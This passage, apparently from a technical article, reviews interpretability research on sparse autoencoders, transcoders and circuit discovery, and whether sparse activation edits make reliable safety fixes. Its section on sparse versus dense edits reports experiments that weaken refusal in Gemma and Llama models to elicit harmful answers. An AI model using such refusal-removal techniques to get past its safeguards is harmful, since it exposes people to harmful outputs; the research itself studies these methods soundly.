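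On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
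| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the top-k SAEs, but that share levelled off at about 8%. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still be important for an uncommon behaviour.

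The check also catches a problem that feature labels can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received convincing automatic explanations, but few reappeared. But a feature that reappears every time may still be wrong. When a mixture of concepts gives a lower training loss than the correct features, as in the experiments with too few active features per token, most training runs will probably learn similar mixtures.

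### Reporting groups instead of single features

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. They reproduced the pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself was much more consistent, so different SAEs had described the same plane with different sets of directions.

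This affects how small an edit appears. Suppose an edit moves the activation by 1 along some direction in such a plane. If one SAE has a feature in exactly that direction, the edit has an L0 of 1 and an L1 size of 1. If another SAE has two features at 45 degrees on either side of it, the same edit has an L0 of 2 and an L1 size of 1.41. The activation changes identically in both cases, so comparing the two lists of features would make the same edit look like two different ones.

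It is better to compare edits from different SAEs by the total change each makes to the activation than by the features each selects. If the totals agree but the features differ, the developer can report the group of features or the subspace without making claims about individual features. If the same feature is selected in nearly every SAE and nearly every sample of prompts, the developer has a reasonable case for naming it.

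The evidence for subspaces is still too coarse to identify a group for any particular edit. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's full dimension, so the reproducible region is very large. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise and may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. A more immediate option is to pool features from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and keep the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, an SAE built this way explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had many fewer unstable features.

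## Testing whether a sparse account matches the model's own mechanism

Resampling the prompts cannot expose a proxy that the selection method picks every time. A better test is to apply sparse methods to networks whose mechanism is already known, either because somebody built it by hand or because the network is small enough to search exhaustively. Most of this work tests sparse explanations, which are claims about the few parts that produce a behaviour, and makes no edits. An edit based on a wrong explanation will probably change the wrong part, but that is an inference. A few newer experiments avoid this inference by editing real language models.

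### A transcoder that memorises an input

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, which transforms the activation at each token position separately. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can replace the block with a transcoder when they trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder models the block's computation, but it may produce the same output through a different computation.

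Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example that is simple enough to check by hand. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For each input x_i, one neuron handles positive values and another handles negative values, and each input affects only its own output. When the inputs are a random mixture of zeros and numbers between −1 and 1, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons.

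Olah then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) appear in 5% of the training data. The original network doesn't treat p specially, but the transcoder learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p. Its features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stay off when p appears.

The sparsity penalty explains why. The correct features represent p with three values of 1, so the L1 penalty is 3. A single feature with a unit-length direction along p needs a value of √3, which lowers the penalty to 1.73. The L0 penalty falls further, from 3 to 1. Olah used a penalty between the two. The same kind of reduction causes feature absorption in SAEs. Memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

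The two computations agree on p but respond differently when the input changes. Suppose the memorising feature is p·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature fires near p. If we lower x₂ from 1 to 0.8, the first three outputs of the original network become 1, 0.8 and 1, while the transcoder's all become 0.8. Someone who relied on the transcoder would conclude that the second input affects all three outputs.

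Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the original network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In the example, the part of the table for the first three inputs and outputs should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the transcoder's table has ones everywhere. The squared differences sum to 6, so adding this sum to the training loss discourages the memorising feature. Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. Training with this comparison removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

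Matching the model's derivatives is an imperfect remedy. A transcoder could match them with features that have steep slopes but barely fire, which would add little to the sparsity penalty. And if a real model packs many features into shared neurons, its derivatives contain interference that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. The example shows that a sparsity penalty can produce a wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens in language models.

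### A transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder must match the original model after every layer, and Olah points out that this limits how far its computation can stray. Cross-layer transcoders loosen that limit. *CLT-Forge* (2026) explains that their features can help reconstruct later layers as well as their own. This is useful when a concept persists through many layers, because one feature can represent it throughout.

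*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates that they can also rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. The demonstration uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d, in two steps:

1. Four neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same two expressions for c and d. If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons equals 1. Otherwise both are 0.
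2. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Four other first-layer features detected pairs that did not differ. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer, but the transcoder's circuit shows no computation in that layer.

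The penalty again favours the wrong account, the lookup table. When the answer is yes, the lookup table needs one active feature in total, whereas a step-by-step account needs two in the first layer and one in the second. If the penalty counts active features, letting a feature write to a second layer adds nothing to it. Some versions also penalise the length of everything a feature writes, but one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers still adds only √2, compared with 2 for two separate features.

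Real models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in each layer. The two types also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues a common software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words related to selling, whereas a cross-layer transcoder made it look as if the model had memorised the text.

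Steering provides some evidence for the first explanation. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. But nobody knows the true mechanism in this case, and the intermediate step may be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders.

A sparse explanation could lead a developer to edit the wrong layer. In the hand-built network, the second-layer neuron is the obvious place to block the answer, but the cross-layer transcoder has no feature there to edit. This risk is an inference from the circuit, since the toy experiment did not compare edits. The network also has only sixteen possible inputs, so a lookup table for it can be unusually small. A computation with many possible inputs would need a much larger one.

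### Thousands of perfect explanations

Even without a transcoder, a network may have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example uses two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

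They first ran every circuit in the network on its own, with everything else removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

A second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, Méloux and colleagues copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. This test is stricter because it measures the effect of changing the neurons. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, counting only matches that were minimal in a technical sense.

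Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

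Some of the 85 circuits probably contain parts they don't need, but choosing the smallest may not identify the model's own mechanism. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other, in which case a general preference for simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

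These networks are tiny, but different circuits for the same behaviour also occur in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Mahale varied the method of analysis instead, and found that the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two different circuits are equivalent descriptions or conflicting ones.

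### Faithfulness, minimality and completeness

Researchers usually judge a circuit by some combination of three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is switched off or replaced. It is minimal if removing any part makes it less faithful. It is complete if it contains all the parts that matter. Researchers usually check completeness by removing the whole circuit and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

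Redundancy causes these tests to conflict. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of logic gates. If either of two pathways, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, they form an OR gate. If the behaviour needs both, they form an AND gate. The tests then give these results:

| Gate | Circuit | Faithful | Minimal | Complete |
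|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| OR | A and B | Yes | No | Yes |
| AND | A only | No | – | Yes, by the usual check |
| AND | A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With an OR gate, the full mechanism fails minimality. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will keep A or B and discard the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the search order or random starting values. Gradient-based methods can miss both, as in the earlier example of a capped sum.

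The same logic applies to edits, though Chen and colleagues did not test any. Switching on A alone would produce the behaviour, so a developer would learn nothing about B from that edit's success. To prevent the behaviour, the developer would have to block both A and B. If B were inactive on all the test prompts, blocking A alone would look like a complete fix.

The usual completeness check can pass an incomplete circuit. If A and B form an AND gate, removing A alone stops the behaviour, so a circuit containing only A passes even though B is missing. *Query Circuits* (2025) therefore measures the faithfulness of both the circuit and everything outside it. If both scores are low, neither contains the whole mechanism. An older, stricter definition of completeness requires that removing any subset of the circuit affects the circuit and the full model in the same way. This would catch a circuit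 that includes A but omits its backup B, because removing A would disable the circuit but not the model. However, checking every subset quickly becomes impractical, since a circuit with 30 parts has more than a billion of them.

Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and combines two searches. One starts from a normal run and corrupts one connection at a time, which finds AND gates but can miss parts of OR gates. The other starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time, which finds OR gates but can miss parts of AND gates. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. They were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have shown any improvement.

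Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit, which might be set to zero, to their average values or to their values on another prompt. Mahale cites earlier work showing that seemingly minor choices of this kind can change the scores considerably, so a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method.

### Testing every subset of an edit

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, directly tested edits that each changed 12 neurons in a language model. Each set of 12 has only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could try them all.

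In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the difference in score between the right and wrong answers, by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

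But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they could not have carried much information about any particular city. The model seems to depend on their roughly constant signal, which setting them to zero removes. Copying values from other questions could reveal this dependence in a way that the comparison with random neurons could not.

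The second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. The main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a prompt that asked only for the main character. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, and in many cases a small subset was enough:

| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest effective subset, by question | Questions with two effective subsets that share no neuron |
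|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

In 17 of the 28 cases where the edit worked, two entirely different sets of neurons could each change the answer. A search for the smallest edit would return only one of them, with no sign that the other existed.

The neurons' effects were roughly additive, which alone can produce several minimal edits, so these sets are not necessarily backup pathways. For example, if the margin is 1.5 and each of four neurons can reduce it by 1, any two will change the answer, which gives six minimal edits. Additivity would also explain why separate sets were more common when the model was less confident: they existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of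 the results, so the exact figures are only suggestive.

Some of the effect also came from general disruption. Copying values from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Even an edit that produces exactly the expected wrong answer may therefore work partly by weakening the model's support for the right answer.

### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

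*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that matter for one behaviour, like the neurons in the capital-city experiment, matter just as much for everything else. It used six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples.

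They measured consistency as the share of an example's list that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set each circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Extra loss on own task, EAP-IG | Extra loss on own task, RelP |
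|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were nearly the same across examples, but also across tasks. Removing the addition circuit, for instance, could damage an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of the neurons that seemed important on one example were important on most others. Part of this inconsistency may be noise, because 10% of a model's neurons is at least 23,000, and many of those are probably marginal.

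In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. If this holds more widely, an edit to a fixed set of features could affect mainly the intended task and still miss most of what matters on any given prompt.

The choice of attribution method also had a large effect on which circuit was found. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

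These ablations are edits, so the results on specificity apply directly to attempts to remove a behaviour by switching off its circuit. Li and Subramani caution that the results apply less directly to steering, which leaves whole components in place. But a developer can easily use the same control by checking whether edits of the same size, chosen for other behaviours, work equally well on the target behaviour.

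### Models trained to have small circuits

All these experiments look for small circuits in models whose training did not encourage them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it.

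For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Removing only these circuits from the model severely damaged performance.

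The best evidence that a circuit matched the model came from a task about nested lists, where the model must decide whether to close one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close too many brackets, and that a very long list would dilute the signal and make it close too few. The full model made both mistakes. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because a circuit that worked differently from the model would probably not have led to these predictions.

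They also tried to use sparse models to edit ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They then changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments test edits directly, but each edit is sparse only in the sparse model, and its translation may change many entries of the ordinary model's activation.

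The sparsity has to be part of training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing most of an image model's weights made its circuits slightly larger, raising their share of the attention heads and MLP units from 7.3% to between 7.8% and 8.8%. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

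### Circuits created by pruning

An important objection applies to pruning, the search for the circuit, rather than to sparse training. Pruning looks for any small set of units that gives the right answers with everything else switched off. In a network with thousands of units, it may find a combination that works in isolation but the full model never uses.

One researcher who repeated the experiments on English text tested whether pruning would also find a small circuit for a nonsense task. The original task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 units, so circuit size helped somewhat to tell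 the two tasks apart, but a 30-unit circuit is small enough that many people would have accepted it as an explanation.

Even on real tasks, the pruned circuits sometimes worked differently from the full model. One attention head normally focuses on the name, but in the pruned circuit it spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. In another case, a unit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

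The differences also affected predictions on new inputs. In a task with two names, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The researcher pruned using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the required accuracy. Many of those 77 circuits then failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender, although the full model put an average probability of 81% on the right pronoun. Pruning to a sparse circuit could therefore still produce one that relied on a shortcut, because the shortcut worked on the sentences used for pruning.

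These experiments switched units off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages usually gave larger circuits, which may also be more faithful, so the original circuits may be less affected. The successful predictions about brackets are even less in doubt, because Gao and colleagues checked them on the full model. They agree that replacing units with their averages is an imperfect test, and they recommend some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces a unit's value with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks that the output stays the same. Another option is to switch off many different subsets of the units outside the circuit. If the circuit is right, the output should change little whichever subset is off, but a circuit that works only when particular units are off should fail.

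## Testing whether a sparse safety fix holds

A safety fix can fail the way the pruned pronoun circuits did, by relying on something that was only correlated with the mechanism in the data. In the three-variable regression, the proxy made its worst predictions only once it was no longer correlated with the true variables. The most informative inputs for testing a fix are therefore those where the proxy or the mechanism is present without the other.

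### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built a test of this kind for a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

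With the small model Pythia-70M, the classifier got just over 60% of the test biographies right. The researchers used attribution to find 67 features that mattered to the classifier, inspected them, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy to 88.5% overall and 76% in the worst-performing group. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still ablated, raised overall accuracy to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating random features had almost no effect.

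This success depended on people choosing profession over gender, not on a preference for small edits. The two predicted the training labels equally well, so searching for the smallest useful set of features gave no basis for that choice. The resulting edit removed most of the features in the circuit. Yin and colleagues also needed people to recognise gender when they corrected a similar classifier with the lasso.

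The test was also easy. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ten of the 55 features accounted for most of the effect. These ten came from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed its context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, while ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. A simpler fix, which needed no autoencoder, was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a classifier on an early layer. This gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group.

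A method can therefore pass this test by recognising a few words. The post proposes harder pairs of concepts, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person. No list of words would separate these pairs, and they would be much closer to the problem of a flattering model.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes, then checked whether the model could still recognise demographic groups. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. For bias related to education, features chosen by correlation worked better. Attribution is a good default for choosing features, but the education result is a reason to test both methods on the behaviour in question.

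### Benchmark scores based on SHIFT

SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for comparing SAEs, includes two scores derived from this work. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) repeats the biased-classifier test but uses a rule instead of a human reader to choose which features to ablate. It ablates the N features whose average values differ most between, for example, biographies of men and women, then measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the features for one class, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

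Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared both scores with the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with known concepts. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose features matched the planted concepts exactly. At the usual setting of N = 10, the perfect SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. These are the rank correlations between each score and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones:

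| Features ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when N was 500, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even when N was 10.

Part of the problem with SCR may be that it ablates a fixed number of features. If a good SAE represents gender with one or two features, SCR still ablates ten, and the others may only correlate with gender. A worse SAE that spreads gender over ten features would be penalized less. Whatever the cause, a high SCR or TPP score is poor evidence that an SAE will support a precise edit.

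The more reliable scores can still miss wrong feature directions. In another test, Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE's features, so that each feature fired on the same text as before but had another feature's direction. Such features would be useless for steering, but two kinds of score hardly changed because they don't depend on the directions. One measures how well a language model's descriptions of the features predict when they fire, and the other measures how accurately small classifiers can use the features' activity. Classification accuracy was 0.858 before shuffling and 0.857 after.

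RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing others, did detect the shuffling. One of its scores, which varied little between repeated runs, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. That score is probably the most relevant in the suite for someone planning an edit, but Chanin could not check it against known concepts because RAVEL requires a real language model.

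### Comparing a sparse edit with a dense one

A good SAE does not guarantee a good edit, so a developer also needs to know whether a dense steering vector would have done better. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that the answer depends heavily on how one sets up the comparison.

If two edits differ in effect, the weaker one may look cleaner only because it does less. Comparing them at equal effect shows how much each damages other abilities, and comparing them at equal size of change to the activations shows how much each changes the behaviour.

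Comparing sparse and dense edits of equal total size is still unfair if the dense edit covers every layer and the sparse edit only one. Suppose a model has ten layers, and a change of size 1 raises some score by 1 at the best layer and by 0.1 at each of the others. A sparse edit of size 1 at the best layer raises the score by 1. A dense edit of the same total size, spread evenly over all ten layers, raises it by only 0.19. The dense edit would do as well if it acted only at the best layer, so the difference comes from the choice of layer, not from sparsity.

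Luo and colleagues therefore added a dense edit in the same layer as the sparse one. They also added a version restricted to the subspace spanned by the selected features' directions. The restricted version tests whether the sparse edit benefits from changing those particular features, or whether any suitable change within that subspace would work as well.

They measured control over refusal by weakening it and counting how often the model gave a harmful and coherent answer to requests it had previously refused. On Gemma-2-9B, the sparse edit seemed more efficient than a dense edit of equal size spread over all layers, with a rate 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The result reversed when every edit acted in the same layer:

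| Size relative to the activation | Sparse edit | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Only the gap between 13.5% and 14.2% could easily be due to chance. A second automated judge gave lower rates in all but one case and ranked the three edits in the same order at every size. At the largest size, the sparse edit also scored 11 to 12 points lower than the dense edits on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

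These edits were sparse only in a loose sense, because they ablated 400, 800 and 1,600 of about 16,000 features. Ablating any one of the top features raised the rate to at most 4%, so a developer looking for a single feature that controls refusal would not have found one in this SAE.

The sparse edit also had a large advantage over dense edits spread across all layers in two other models, but Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer comparison on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sparse edit's rate was 30 to 38 points higher at equal size. The all-layer dense edit never exceeded 6% on Llama at any strength, so it was an easy baseline to beat. In Gemma-2-27B, the sparse edit reached 75% at a relative size of 0.28, while the smallest dense edit tested reached 43% at 0.60. Given the reversal on Gemma-2-9B, we can't tell how much of either advantage comes from sparsity.

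These findings do not necessarily conflict with the advantage that Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found for L1, because their result was about how the autoencoder was trained, not how many features the edit changed.

Luo and colleagues also show that an edit can easily seem to control a behaviour when it has mostly disrupted the model. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, one judge rated 48% of answers harmful and coherent after a sparse edit, while another found that fewer than 1% carried out the harmful request. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was also 44 to 50 points lower than with dense edits of equal size.

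### Adding refusal instead of removing it

A safety fix would usually strengthen refusal. Luo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, using harmful requests that the unedited model answered 91% of the time. At a relative size of 0.30, a sparse edit that strengthened the refusal features reduced that rate to 12%, while dense steering reduced it to 29%. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 70% to 40% with the sparse edit and only to 68% with dense steering.

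For nearly the same improvement in safety, the sparse edit lowered mathematics accuracy much more than the dense edit did. A sparse edit of size 0.24 brought the rate of harmful answers down to 17% and lowered the mathematics score by about 19 points, to 51%. A dense edit of size 0.42 brought the rate down to 18% and lowered the score by about 2 points, to 68%.

Comparing the edits at equal size favours the sparse one in this case, while comparing them at equal effect favours the dense one. Developers should normally give more weight to the comparison at equal effect, because users experience the model's behaviour, not how far its activations moved. Luo and colleagues conclude that sparse edits are better for removing a behaviour and dense edits for adding one. Their results on Gemma-2-9B support the claim about adding behaviours but contradict the claim about removing them, since dense edits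 in the same layer also removed refusal more efficiently.

### Accurate representations without successful corrections

A fix can also fail to change the behaviour, even when the model's activations clearly contain the relevant information. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, of which physicians had judged 144 to contain a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the 144. But a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

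Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's 79 misses without losing its 65 correct detections. For the sparse edit, they clamped the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards at their average values in the correctly detected cases. For the dense edit, they steered along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards:

| Edit | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
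|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| 20 random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Dense direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Dense direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Doubling the values of the hazard features made no difference. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But editing the random features had no effect either, so it is unclear from this experiment whether they chose the wrong features or made an edit too weak to matter. They trained their own SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features fired on each token. Changing 20 features would be a small intervention in such an SAE, and the result is weak evidence about better SAEs.

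The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers classified the answers by keywords, and when they refined the classifier, the share of hazards counted as flagged by the model rose from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have used the source of each case as a proxy for hazard. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The written cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did much better, so it must have detected more than the source, but some of its accuracy could come from differences in writing style. These differences could also explain some of the association between hazards and the 3,695 features significantly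 associated with them. Comparing hazardous and harmless cases from the same source would show how much of the association remains.

Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe to flag cases for human review instead of steering the model. This would avoid the problem of editing, but a probe that relied on writing style could still miss hazards.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Testing every candidate feature takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to predict which ones will have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activation in different contexts. It measured stability, which is how consistently the edit shifted the output in the same direction, and collateral spread, which is the number of later features that changed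 noticeably for a given effect on the output.

Duan then tried to predict these results from statistics that require no editing, such as how much a feature's direction overlaps with those of other features, how often it fires alongside them and how strongly it directly affects the next-token scores. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features that changed, depending on the model.

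Features that Duan predicted to be clean also did better on fresh contexts than those predicted to be messy, but not always in both stability and collateral spread. In GPT-2 they were more stable and had less collateral spread. Only the difference in stability was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the difference in collateral spread was clear in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a rule developed for one model may not work for another. A change in later features may be part of the intended effect, so low collateral spread does not guarantee that the model's other abilities are intact.

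Overlap between feature directions may be a particular problem for small edits. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that crowded features, whose directions lie close to many others, can trigger refusal at a much lower steering strength than isolated features. An L1 penalty would therefore tend to favour crowded features. In Duan's GPT-2 experiment, more crowded features also tended to change a larger number of later features. If both patterns held in the same model, a search for the smallest edit would tend to select features with more side effects. Nobody has yet shown this for a safety fix, but it would be easy to check by comparing how crowded the selected and unselected features are.

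Good results on ordinary prompts also don't rule out the behaviour returning by another route. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* reports that researchers have restored suppressed behaviour while the edited features stayed suppressed.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a model refuses only 60% of harmful requests. A developer finds a feature that seems to represent harmful intent and plans to triple its value wherever it fires. But four-fifths of the harmful prompts the developer used to find the feature were about chemistry, and the harmless ones were about cooking, so the feature might represent chemistry instead.

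The developer should first fix the feature and the strength of the edit, then write new prompts that separate harm from chemistry in both directions. This means including harmful requests on other topics as well as harmless chemistry questions. Here is what four explanations of the edit predict:

| Measurement | Harmful intent | Chemistry | General push to refuse | Damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
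| Refusals, harmful chemistry | Rise | Rise | Rise | Unclear |
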